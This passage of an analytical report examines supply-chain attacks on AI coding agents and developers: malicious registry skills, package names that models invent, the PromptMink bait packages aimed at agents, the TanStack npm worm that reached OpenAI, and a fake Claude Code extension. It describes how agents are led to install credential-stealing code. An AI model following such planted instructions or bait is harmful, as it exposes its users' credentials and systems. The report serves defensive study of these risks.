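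ESET and Ox both sell protection against the threats they counted, so an outside check would be valuable. The companies would first have to publish a definition of each label and a list of the flagged items, including each item's exact version and date, because skills change and registries delete them. Someone with no product to sell could then review a random sample of the flagged items, preferably with a second reader who did not know the first reader's verdicts. They would also need to review a sample of the items that passed, to estimate how many attacks each scanner missed.

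Such a check could greatly change the totals. SpiderRating confirmed only 42 of its 552 flagged items, or about 8%, and NorthEcho confirmed none of its seven. But NorthEcho worked from copies of the servers' source code, so it could not see what a publisher-run server actually sends. Vendors with better scanners may have far fewer false alarms, but outsiders can't tell without published lists.

### What registry controls would have stopped

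A registry can review each skill before listing it. The Paperclip skills would have passed such a review on 5 July, because their files were identical to the originals. At that point, a reviewer could have caught the attack only by checking who the publisher was and noticing the imitation of another project's name. That check is easy when a project is well known, and registries could reserve the names of popular projects for their owners.

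Reviewing every change would have given the registry another chance to catch the campaign on 11 July. These registries are so large that most of the review would have to be automated, and skills.sh already used three outside scanners before the campaign began. Either the scanners missed the new setup guide or their results did not stop people from installing the skills. A month earlier, Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) had reported that malicious skills the security firm created as a test got past the scanners at both ClawHub and skills.sh. Simple checks of tool descriptions have similar limits. Shaikh and Montaruli's check rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because these named another tool.

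Digital signatures would not have helped much. A signature proves that a file comes from the holder of a certain key and that nobody has altered it since. The attacker published both the clean and the malicious versions, so they could have signed both with the same key. Signing protects users when someone takes over an honest publisher's account without getting the key. It would have exposed this attacker only if the registry had also required a signature from the real Paperclip project.

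Pinning versions, as Trail of Bits recommends, would have protected some users. Anyone who installed the skills before 11 July and refused updates would not have received the malicious guide, although the copied Paperclip program had been unsafe since 6 July. Someone who installed them on 12 July would have pinned the malicious version. Pinning also covers only the skill itself, and the guide fetched its program from the attacker's server when the agent ran it. Waiting two days after each release before installing it would have blocked both of the attacker's PyPI packages. On skills.sh, the wait would have had to be more than three weeks, because it took that long for anyone to report the change.

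Trail of Bits would prefer organisations to keep their own small collections of approved skills and stop using public marketplaces for sensitive work. Such a collection would probably have stopped the campaign at any organisation that took its Paperclip skills from the real project. But someone has to maintain the collection, and employees lose access to most of what the public registries offer.

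Narrow permissions would have limited the damage even after every other control had failed. If the agent had worked in an isolated environment containing only the project, the program could not have read the 71 locations in the user's home folder. It could still have searched the 56 in the project, where developers often keep passwords for the software they are writing. Blocking connections to unapproved addresses would have stopped the download and the theft. That rule is awkward for an agent that installs new software, because the agent has to contact servers nobody has approved yet. The user could approve each new address, but might approve the attacker's server too, because the skill would already have described it as part of the supported installation.

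## Packages that language models invent or are led to recommend

The attacker on skills.sh imitated a real project, but attackers can also use the names of nonexistent packages that language models sometimes recommend when they write code. If models keep recommending the same name, anyone can register it on npm or PyPI, publish malicious code under it, and wait for people or agents to install it.

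Root.cz's Czech article *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with the word "slopsquatting" for this attack. He coined it in April 2025 from "AI slop" and "typosquatting", an older attack that relies on misspelled names.

### Why the same invented names return

A model produces a package name as it produces any other text, by choosing likely next tokens. Nothing checks the name against the registry unless the software around the model looks it up. Package names follow conventions, so a model can easily produce a plausible name for a package that does not exist.

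Researchers don't fully understand why models invent package names. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, tested some explanations. Packages that PyPI had since deleted made up only 0.17% of the invented Python names. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages, so the models had apparently mixed up the two languages. Models also invented more names for topics that had become popular in the previous year, which they had probably seen less of in training.

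*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) suggests that models may also learn wrong package names from tutorials, which often refer to a package by an informal name or by the name a program uses to load it. Either can differ from the name needed to install the package. AI companies train on much the same public text, so their models may learn the same wrong name. Churilov tested five models and found 104 package names that all five had invented.

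An invented name is more useful to an attacker if the model repeats it. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. An attacker can therefore ask a model ordinary programming questions and register the invented names that keep returning, without seeing anyone's conversations. Churilov estimates that a search on the scale of his study costs about $1,160 in model fees, and registering the names is free.

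Typosquatting depends on a person's mistake, such as swapping two letters in the name of a popular package. Registries can anticipate this, and npm refuses new names that are too close to existing ones. This kind of check would miss most invented names because they are not close to any real name. In the USENIX study, only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two edits of a real one (an edit adds, removes or replaces one character), and 48.6% were at least six edits away.

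The study did not count how many invented names were blends of two real ones, although Root.cz repeats a claim by the security company Aikido that the study found 38% were. That figure seems to come from the study's finding that 37.9% of invented names were three to five edits from a real package's name.

Registry rules may work better on the names that several models share. Of Churilov's 104 names, 54 were one edit away from the name of a registered package. About five million names are registered, though, so that package may be obscure. He had earlier sent PyPI's security team a list of more than 100 Python names, and the team replied that only 41 of them could be registered under its rules.

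### How often models invent packages

Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 19.7% of those cases the package did not exist. That average mostly describes open models, which made up 13 of the 16. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) still presents the figure as current, but the models tested date from 2023 and 2024.

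Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries.

| Model or group | Tested | Share of named packages that did not exist |
|---|---|---|
| 13 open models, average | 2024 | 21.7% |
| 3 commercial models, average | 2024 | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the lowest of the 16 | 2024 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | 2026 | 4.8% |
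| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2026 | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 4.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2026 | 3.6% |

DeepSeek V3.2 is now level with the commercial models, but none of the five clearly improves on the best model of 2024. The comparison between the two years is rough because the studies collected package names differently. Only 7% of the outputs in the USENIX study contained an install command, so the team also asked each model which packages were needed. Churilov instead took them from the install commands and import statements in the code. His paper is a single-author preprint that he has already corrected substantially. Earlier versions gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they counted correct import statements as inventions.

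Small models that people run on their own computers still invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight mostly small models. One of them invented nearly half of the packages it named.

The risk per answer is lower. In Churilov's study, 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained an invented package. He did not test agents that look up packages as they work, and these may do considerably better.

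### react-codeshift

An invented name can also spread without an attacker. One such name, react-codeshift, blends the names of jscodeshift, Facebook's general tool for rewriting code automatically, and react-codemod, a similar tool from the team behind React, a popular library for building web pages. It is five single-character edits from react-codemod and six from jscodeshift, so it doesn't look like a misspelling of either.

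On 17 October 2025, someone added 47 skills written by a language model to a public GitHub repository, apparently without reviewing them. At least two included instructions for agents to run react-codeshift with npx, which downloads a package from npm and runs it in one step. A skill can therefore contain a dangerous instruction even when its author meant no harm.

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, found the name while searching for commands that mentioned packages nobody had published. He registered it on 14 January 2026, before an attacker could, and left the package empty. By then, 237 repositories contained the name, none of them a major project. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces them all to the October commit. About 100 were copies that kept the file in its original place, and one user had copied it into more than 30 repositories of their own.

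The package had about 74 downloads on its first day, which Eriksen attributes to security scanners and services that copy the whole registry. Over the next five days it had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3. He would expect none for a package nobody uses, so he concludes that these 12 downloads came from agents following the skill. Some probably did, but the counts don't identify the downloader, and some may have come from people running the command or from other scanners. An attacker in Eriksen's place might have reached a few machines a day. A summary on daily.dev wrongly says the package was downloaded from 237 repositories, which is the number that mentioned its name.

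### Harm from invented names so far

An earlier experiment had far more downloads. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, noticed that models kept recommending a package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist. In January 2024, he published a harmless package under that name. It was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, according to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Root.cz adds that Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the documentation of one of its projects. If scanners usually account for fewer than 100 downloads, many people or programs must have asked for the package by name.

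Attackers have been slower to exploit this than these results might suggest. Churilov followed 2,282 invented names for about six months, and people registered 25 of them in that time. One of those packages contained malware, and npm removed it. He did not inspect 22 of the others, and researchers may have reserved some of them, as Eriksen did. Near the start of that period, Churilov accidentally published his list of shared names. The published names attracted no more registrations than the rest, but the study was too small to detect anything except a large effect.

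The models suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it, before his test. An attacker who managed to register one of these names again would get visitors from the models' recommendations.

According to Root.cz, Koi linked the package names in PhantomRaven, a campaign it exposed in October 2025, to slopsquatting. OpenSourceMalware gives a package called Events Channel, with 168,000 downloads, as an example of an invented name that attackers have exploited. But a download count does not show how many people installed a package on a model's advice, or what they lost. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a demonstration in which researchers used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants. There is still no publicly confirmed case of mass harm from an invented name.

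### PromptMink

Attackers can also choose a package name themselves and try to make agents recommend it. The security company ReversingLabs says one group did this in a campaign it calls PromptMink. In *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, Pezo (2026) counts more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months, aimed mostly at cryptocurrency programmers.

The attackers put the bait and the malicious code in separate packages. The bait, @solana-launchpad/sdk, offered working cryptocurrency functions and contained no harmful code. Its dependencies were mostly popular, legitimate packages, but they included @validate-sdk/v2, which searched the computer for files that often hold passwords and wallet keys and sent them to the attackers. Anyone who installed the first package also got the second. When npm removed an earlier version of the malicious package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published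 the same code under a new name that day and made the bait depend on it, so the bait kept whatever reputation it had built up.

Pezo suspects that the attackers wrote for coding agents, because they boasted in each package's documentation about how well it worked. An agent looking for a tool may judge a package largely by that text. He also points out that attackers can test their wording on a model before they publish, which they can't do with a human victim.

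Pezo found two cases in which agents seem to have been fooled. In January 2026, a bot named Zora wrote on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post about their work, that @solana-launchpad/sdk had a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency. On 28 February, a commit co-authored by Claude Opus added the same package to openpaw-graveyard, an automated trading agent apparently built for a programming contest. This gave the attackers a way to steal from the wallets of people who ran the agent, but Pezo reports no amount stolen.

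The co-author line shows that Claude worked on the change, but not whether Claude or the human developer chose the package. Pezo also writes that the packages have fooled agents more often than people, but two cases are too few to establish that. Cases involving agents are also easier to find, because agents sign their commits and post about what they used. The attackers had a model write much of their material, and one documentation file still contained the model's question about whether to disguise that file too. Model-written documentation tends to be thorough whether or not the attackers had agents in mind. Pezo's reading is plausible, but the attackers may have just wanted to convince anyone who looked.

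ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group that it had previously linked to fake job interviews used to send programmers malicious code. Pezo bases this on the attackers' use of Vercel's hosting service, their interest in cryptocurrency, the structure of the web addresses that received stolen data, and their six months of work on a single package. Many criminals use ordinary hosting and steal cryptocurrency, so those two clues are weak. The packages also overlap with campaigns that others have attributed to North Korea, which is better evidence if those attributions are right. The malware itself is inconclusive, because Pezo thinks the attackers wrote it from scratch instead of adapting the group's known programs. The Hacker News (2026) reports the attribution as ReversingLabs' finding. North Korea is a reasonable suspect, but the public case depends heavily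 on one company's analysis.

### The missing pause

When a chatbot suggests a package, a developer has to copy and run the command, and may look up the package first. An agent can choose a package, install it and run its code before anyone has seen the name. Critics of coding agents argue that this removes the moment when a person would have noticed something wrong.

Churchill describes a case in which a coding agent recommended a package to an engineer at Softjourn, a software company that requires staff to check every package an AI suggests. The engineer decided not to install it after finding that its source code had been online for only a few days and that almost nobody had downloaded it. The agent had invented the package's name, and an attacker had registered that name and added malware. This is a second-hand account in a company newsletter, but the check is simple and would often work.

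Many developers don't make that check. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen recalls following a project's official instructions to run a package that turned out not to exist. If an attacker had registered it, npx would have asked him whether to proceed, and he admits he would have pressed "y", as everyone does. The prompt shows the package's name and version, which don't help a developer tell malware from a legitimate tool. The name came from the project's own documentation, so unclaimed names are not only a problem with models.

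Agents shorten the time available to catch a mistake. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) describes how researchers registered an unclaimed package name they had found in documentation written for AI agents. A coding agent at a Fortune 500 company contacted their server in less than an hour.

The critics are probably right that agents make the problem worse, though nobody has measured how many bad installations developers used to prevent by pausing before they installed a package. The pause may have protected other people more than the developer who paused, because one careful person in a hundred can report a malicious package and have it removed for the other 99. With agents, there may be no careful person to report it. But restoring the pause for every installation would mostly bring back the habit of pressing "y" without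 checking.

### Checks an agent can make

The Softjourn engineer checked a package's age and number of downloads. Software can check both, along with the publisher's history, before every installation.

Checking that a package exists is not enough because, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, a name passes that test as soon as an attacker registers it. An existing package can also be the wrong one. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats text tables and was last updated in 2012, while the PDF tool is called tabula-py.

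Checking a package's age and download count would catch most newly registered names, as would delaying installation of new releases. Neither would have helped much against PromptMink, because the bait package was about five months old when the February commit added it, and an attacker can inflate a download count.

Developers can also reduce inventions by giving the model a list of relevant real packages before it answers. In the 2026 test of small models, this cut the rate from 24.7% to 11.5%. Spracklen and colleagues cut one model's rate from 16.1% to 2.7% by retraining it on valid answers, but its score on a standard programming test fell from 51% to 25%. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking each package name while the model is still writing it, to eliminate inventions altogether. These methods don't protect against malicious packages that really exist.

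An agent can check for such packages in a database of known malware. Pezo shows Google's Gemini advising a user against @solana-launchpad/sdk after looking it up with ReversingLabs' tool. ReversingLabs had already identified the package as part of the campaign, so the example shows that an agent will heed a warning but doesn't show whether it would have spotted the danger unaided.

The strongest of these controls is an allow-list, which lets the agent install only packages that somebody has approved. It would have blocked react-codeshift no matter who owned the name. It would also have stopped PromptMink, but only if it covered dependencies as well as the packages an agent asks for, since a reviewer could easily have approved the bait. The installation software, not the model, has to enforce the list.

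An agent that needs a package outside the approved list has to stop and wait. A team could let its agents install approved packages freely and send only the others to a person for review. That person would see far fewer requests than a developer who has to confirm every installation, and would have more reason to read them.

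## The TanStack package worm that reached OpenAI

A list of approved packages offers little protection when someone publishes a malicious version of a package on the list. On 11 May 2026, attackers did this to TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. They published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm in about six minutes. The code stole credentials from the computers that installed it and used some of those credentials to tamper with more packages. The computers that installed it included two OpenAI employees' devices.

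Tanner Linsley published TanStack's post-mortem the same day. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it, including its list of questions he had not yet answered, such as how many people downloaded the malicious versions.

### How a stranger's code got into a release

The attack began the day before, when someone copied TanStack's Router repository on GitHub and gave the copy an unrelated name, which kept it out of searches for copies of Router. They added the malicious code under the name "claude", with a made-up email address. Linsley notes that this was not Anthropic's Claude.

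On the morning of 11 May, the attacker submitted the changes to TanStack as a pull request. GitHub normally runs a project's workflows on a newcomer's pull request only after a maintainer approves, and no one approved TanStack's main tests. But another workflow, which measured how a proposed change would affect the size of the finished package, used a trigger called pull_request_target. This trigger needs no approval and runs the workflow as part of the main project. Linsley considers it safe for jobs such as labelling a pull request, but this workflow also built the attacker's code, which meant running it.

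The workflow's author had seen the danger and given the job read-only permissions. These stopped the job from changing TanStack's code but not from saving files to the cache, because GitHub uses a separate token for that. As at Cline, the workflow shared its cache with the workflow that publishes releases. The attacker saved a tampered set of packages under the name that the release workflow would look for. Two minutes later, they removed the changes from the pull request and closed it, so anyone who looked at it afterwards saw no changes.

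The tampered files stayed in the cache for almost eight hours. At 19:15 UTC, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, and the release workflow loaded the files and ran the attacker's code. TanStack used trusted publishing, so the machine held no long-lived npm token, but the workflow could request a short-lived one. The attacker's code read that token from the machine's memory and used it to upload packages straight to npm. The workflow never reached its own publishing step because its tests had failed. A minute after the first merge, another merge started a second run, which published a second malicious version of each package at 19:26.

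The attacker needed all three weaknesses: a workflow that built strangers' code, a cache shared with the release workflow, and a publishing token that any code in the release workflow could reach. None of them was new. Adnan Khan had described the cache technique in 2024, and attackers had used the same memory-reading script in March 2025 against tj-actions/changed-files, a component for GitHub workflows. The TanStack attacker left in the comment crediting the script's source. Linsley concedes that nobody had audited the project's use of pull_request_target, which programmers had long known to be dangerous.

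Trusted publishing would have protected Cline. It made the TanStack attack harder by forcing the attacker to steal a token while a release was running, but the attack still succeeded.

### What a provenance attestation proves

The malicious packages looked like legitimate releases on npm. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) points out that they were signed and had provenance attestations. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and release workflow because the attacker's code ran inside that workflow, on the project's main branch, and could use the workflow's identity.

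An attestation therefore shows which pipeline produced a package and that nobody has altered the package since, but not that a maintainer approved the release, that the tests passed, or that the package contains only what is in the public source code. A user who checked the TanStack packages' provenance on 11 May would have found nothing wrong. To catch the attack, someone would have had to rebuild the packages from source and compare the results, or npm would have had to check which workflow step uploaded them. Linsley suggests a check of the second kind.

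Checking for attestations does catch simpler attacks, such as the tampered Cline release, which had no attestation. On 19 May, eight days after the TanStack attack, StepSecurity reported three malicious versions of Microsoft's durabletask package on PyPI, with no matching release or build in Microsoft's repository. The attackers had obtained real publishing credentials and bypassed the build pipeline, so a user who required a record of the build could have rejected all three.

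Trusted publishing itself also had a flaw. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) describes research by Bloom Security, which found that npm identified trusted repositories by name instead of by permanent ID. Bloom counted more than 1,500 packages that could be attacked this way without stolen credentials. GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report.

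### From TanStack to other packages

The malicious code ran during installation. It collected keys for cloud services, GitHub, npm and remote logins, and sent them out through an encrypted messenger's file-sharing network, so the attackers needed no server of their own. It then spread as a worm by finding the other packages the victim maintained and publishing new versions of them with the same code inside.

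The attack was part of a campaign that the attackers call Mini Shai-Hulud. According to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, the security company Socket dates the campaign to 29 April, links it to an earlier attack on packages related to the software maker SAP, and suspects a group named TeamPCP.

TanStack's figures of 42 packages and 84 versions cover only its own software. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) lists at least 169 packages and 373 versions across npm and PyPI as of 12 May, based on tracking by Aikido and Snyk, though the numbers were still changing. UiPath, which makes software for automating office work, accounted for 65 of the 169 packages. Others came from Guardrails AI, the search project OpenSearch, and the French AI company Mistral.

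Mistral had a malicious package on each registry. In a notice reproduced by Backlist (2026), Microsoft's threat researchers wrote that the malicious code in version 2.4.6 of Mistral's Python package ran when a program loaded the package, then downloaded a second program. According to Borecraft's (2026) summary of Microsoft's other findings, the second program stole credentials on Linux machines and avoided Russian ones. It also had a destructive function, tied to Israel and Iran, with a one-in-six chance of running. Borecraft had not verified how the attackers got into the package, so the worm may have spread there by itself or someone may have used stolen credentials by hand.

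Attackers also used the configuration files of AI coding assistants. NewMaxx lists persistence in programmers' editors as a feature of the May worm, but a later attack is a clearer example. On 5 June, someone added such configuration files to Microsoft's Azure/durabletask repository, using a contributor's account that attackers had taken over earlier. Kurmi (2026), of StepSecurity, reports that the files ran a credential-stealing program when a developer opened the repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code. Because opening the repository was enough, the attacker apparently did not have to persuade a model of anything. GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four of Microsoft's organisations.

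### OpenAI's two devices

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices. OpenAI then saw unauthorised access to some of the internal code repositories those employees could open, along with attempts to take credentials. It confirmed that the attackers had taken "only limited credential material" from the repositories and no other information or code.

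OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. It also found no misuse of the stolen credentials. The company isolated the affected devices and accounts, replaced every credential in the affected repositories, temporarily restricted the release of new code, and hired an outside forensics firm.

These are OpenAI's own findings, published two days after the attack, and OpenAI does not name the firm it hired. They are plausible, because the worm mainly collected credentials and OpenAI would have had to retract a false statement if stolen data had later appeared. But the attackers got into a leading AI company's code repositories through a web-development library, and OpenAI is the only source for the claim that they took little.

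The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its applications. A thief with a certificate and its private key could make a fake ChatGPT application look genuine. OpenAI's main text mentions certificates for iOS, macOS and Windows, and its FAQ adds Android. OpenAI reported no malware signed with the certificates but decided to replace them all.

Only Mac users had to do anything. OpenAI asked them to update its applications by 12 June, when it would fully revoke the old certificate and macOS would start to block new downloads and launches of applications signed with it. Revoking it immediately could have locked users out of their applications. OpenAI could wait because macOS also checks for notarization, Apple's separate approval of an application, and OpenAI had arranged for Apple to refuse any new approvals under the old certificate. macOS would therefore have blocked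 a fake application unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

### The Axios incident

The same thing had happened to Mac users a few weeks earlier. On 31 March, attackers published two malicious versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript library for sending web requests. They had tricked its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, with a scheme designed for him. According to Saayman's account in The Hacker News (2026), they posed as the founder of a well-known company and invited him to a convincing Slack workspace, where channels shared the company's LinkedIn posts. The attackers then took over his npm account. The Hacker News also reported that Google attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group.

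The malicious Axios versions were available for about three hours, according to Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*. During that time, an automated workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran one of these versions. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably did not get the signing certificate, partly because of the order of the workflow's steps. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway and gave users until 8 May to update. It had to replace its Mac certificate again five days after that deadline.

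OpenAI blamed two errors in the workflow's configuration. The workflow referred to an outside component by a label that the component's owner could move to new code, and it set no minimum age for new packages. After the incident, OpenAI sped up its rollout of a minimum package age, software that checks where packages come from, and better protection for the credentials in its build pipeline.

OpenAI introduced these controls in phases, and they had not reached the two employees' devices by 11 May, six weeks after the Axios attack. OpenAI says that the updated configuration would have prevented the download. This would presumably have been mainly because of the release-age delay, since the TanStack packages could pass a provenance check. Six weeks is not unusually long for changing the settings on every computer in a large company, but a release-age delay can be a single line in a configuration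 file, and OpenAI knew from Axios what could happen without it.

### How long to wait

The events of 11 May show how long such a delay needs to be. The attackers published the malicious versions at 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. At about 19:50, an outside researcher posted a public warning with technical details and told npm. Linsley writes that the warning came within 20 minutes, but the times he lists put it 24 to 30 minutes after publication. The maintainers could not delete the packages themselves, because npm does not allow this when other packages depend on them. Linsley asked npm to do it at about 20:30, and at about 21:00 he began marking the versions as deprecated, which warns users but does not stop an installation. npm removed the files later that evening, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*.

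A one-hour delay on installing new package versions would have protected a developer at 19:45 but not at 20:45, when both malicious versions were more than an hour old and npm still offered them. A one-day delay would have blocked them until the evening of 12 May, by which time they were gone. The delay has to last until the registry removes the package, even if a researcher gives a prompt warning.

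A one-day cooldown would also have covered the three hours of the Axios attack and the eight hours of the Cline release. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that malicious versions of chalk, debug and other very popular npm packages lasted about two hours in September 2025. Datadog Security Labs puts the s1ngularity attack, which also targeted npm packages, at around four hours.

Other attacks last longer. William Woodruff, whose articles made the case for these delays, examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight were discovered in less than a week (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*). He recommends waiting seven days, but GitHub chose three as the default for Dependabot, its tool for updating packages, to avoid delaying updates longer than necessary.

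A delay can also hold back a fix that users need. Dependabot sensibly exempts security updates, but if a registry relied on maintainers to mark releases as urgent, an attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account could mark a malicious release as urgent too.

Developers can easily bypass a delay by accident. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Cal Paterson points out that a project's settings don't apply when someone installs a package outside that project. A company therefore needs the delay set on every device, including those its AI agents use. Adebayo reports that Bloom's research found agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and up to 350 on a developer's.

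### If everyone waited

Critics of release-age delays argue that a delay only works if somebody else installs the package first. If everyone waited a week, they say, nobody would notice the malware until the week was over.

*Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports two answers from Woodruff. Some people will always want the newest version. More importantly, security companies and registries have strong reasons to look for malware before any customer installs it. In the discussion under carlana's post of *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Woodruff adds that scanning firms, not victims, discovered the attacks on Trivy, a security tool, and LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI models, though the attacks did have victims.

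The TanStack attack supports his view. The researcher who raised the alarm had analysed the packages, and Socket called Linsley soon afterwards to confirm the problem. Researchers can read a package's code or run it on an isolated machine without a company having to risk its own credentials.

Detection was partly luck, however. Linsley believes that the attack was easy to notice because the malicious code broke TanStack's tests, and that a more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for hours longer. Even then, a one-day delay would probably have been enough. The objection is stronger for malware that scanners can't recognise and that becomes apparent only on a real victim's computer. A universal delay would mostly postpone the harm from such an attack, and GitHub accepts that waiting does little against a backdoor that an attacker leaves dormant.

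Paterson argues that delays are unfair because people who set one use everyone who hasn't as unpaid testers. He proposes that the registry hold each new release for a few days while scanners and volunteers examine it, before offering it to the public. The registry would also notify the maintainers. TanStack had no alarm of its own and learned of the attack from outsiders, so notice of 84 unexpected releases would have been very useful.

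This would protect people who have never heard of the setting. Woodruff agrees it would be better but thinks it would be hard to take instant publication away from programmers who are used to it. GitHub has since outlined a plan for npm that includes a review period before publication, according to devtake. Until registries hold releases themselves, waiting a few days before installing a new release is an easy precaution, and nothing in the scanning firms' record suggests it would stop working if more people did it.

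### Later attacks and AI companies' packages

Wiz's *durabletask* attributes the May durabletask releases to the same campaign and traces them to an account that also appeared in another wave of attacks. Attacks on packages continued through the summer. On 14 July, Microsoft (2026) found five malicious versions of packages from AsyncAPI, a project for describing how programs exchange messages. All five were published within about 90 minutes.

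Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that attackers tampered with agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building AI agents, which had about 190,000 downloads a month. Two malicious versions appeared on PyPI on 17 November. They included a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the code could steal credentials even if the developer never used the framework. The framework itself worked normally.

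The code searched for passwords and keys in the usual places and also tried to request new access tokens from cloud services. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder concludes that a build system that can request tokens is itself a credential. The attacker at TanStack had exploited the same ability. Replacing stolen keys is therefore not enough, and StepSecurity advises victims to review which systems may request tokens. StepSecurity has not confirmed that any cloud service issued a token to the attackers.

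PyPI quarantined the first malicious version after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. Two minutes later, the attacker uploaded another, which lasted about eight minutes. TechRadar estimates around 150 downloads, based on the package's average download rate. That figure fits the first version alone, and the second would add nearly 40. The true number is unknown, and some of the downloads probably came from scanners. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft. Waiting even one hour to install new releases would have blocked both versions.

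Novaknown's *Four Suppliers Shipped Attacks to Customers; Only Optimizely Says How* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that someone uploaded the releases "without authorization", and reports that Wiz believes the attacker had a certificate and private key for Microsoft's internal release-signing service. Microsoft closed the framework's code repository as a precaution and at the end of November still could not say when it would reopen, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* notes that the published record does not link the attack to any known campaign, so it may be unrelated to the TanStack worm.

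A similar attack had hit LiteLLM on 24 March, according to *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Willison, 2026). PyPI confirmed the attack in an incident report that also covered Telnyx, a package unrelated to AI.

There is little sign that the TanStack attackers singled out AI companies. They began with a general web library, and their worm spread wherever stolen credentials gave it access. It also reached Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software for computer systems. Mandiant, a security firm that investigated for Grafana, found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users. OpenAI describes the attack as part of a shift from targeting individual companies to targeting shared software. The people who deceived Saayman likewise wanted control of Axios, which OpenAI and many others used.

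The attackers behind the malicious LiteLLM, Mistral and agent-framework releases chose software for AI developers, or at least took the chance when they got it. But the agent-framework code looked for Amazon, Microsoft and GitHub credentials as well as OpenAI and Hugging Face keys, much as it would have on any programmer's machine. Unlike most ordinary software firms, AI companies have names that millions of people will trust when they download a new tool. OpenAI replaced its certificates to protect that trust, and other attackers exploited it without a certificate by publishing a fake extension for Claude Code.

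## Stolen keys at Fireworks AI and a fake Claude Code extension

The fake extension appeared on 29 October 2026 in the marketplace of Cursor, a SpaceX-owned code editor with built-in AI. An extension is an add-on program that runs inside the editor, and this one was an altered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It tried to give a stranger remote access to the user's computer. The attacker's route to the marketplace began with a key that Cursor had given to Fireworks AI, a supplier that runs and trains AI models for other companies.

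### From one key to the marketplace

The fullest account is Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November. Cursor shared data with Fireworks through a cloud storage bucket and gave Fireworks a read-only key to it. According to Cursor, Fireworks exposed this key, and the attacker used it to copy data from the bucket.

The bucket held traces, which are records of coding agents' sessions. Most were from 2025, and all came from sessions without Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to train models on them. A few still contained credentials. Cursor says the theft exposed traces from fewer than 0.05% of users and credentials from less than 0.01% of customers. But the attacker needed only a few working credentials to go further.

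The credentials let the attacker into some of the business software that Cursor's staff use. There the attacker found archived source code, customer support emails, usage figures, summaries of agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to the support team. Cursor does not explain why agent sessions would contain keys to its own tools. Perhaps its engineers use Cursor and some of their sessions were in the bucket, though this is a guess.

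A credential from this internal data gave the attacker access to the marketplace's cache. Cursor gets its extensions from Open VSX, a public registry, and delivers cached copies to users. The attacker replaced copies in the cache, so anyone who checked Open VSX that day would have found only the genuine extension. The attackers at Cline and TanStack had also exploited a cache, but in those cases it held files used to build software. Because Cursor's cache held finished extensions, the attacker did not have to interfere with anyone's release process.

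Cursor may already have known about the intrusion by then. Its account describes the discovery and the deactivation of Fireworks' key before it describes the fake extension, but gives no date for either. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* also puts the events in that order. If this is right, Cursor was replacing stolen credentials while the attacker was trying them, and the attacker used this one before Cursor replaced it. Deactivating the first key could not have prevented this, because the attacker had already copied the files.

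### A backdoor that mostly failed

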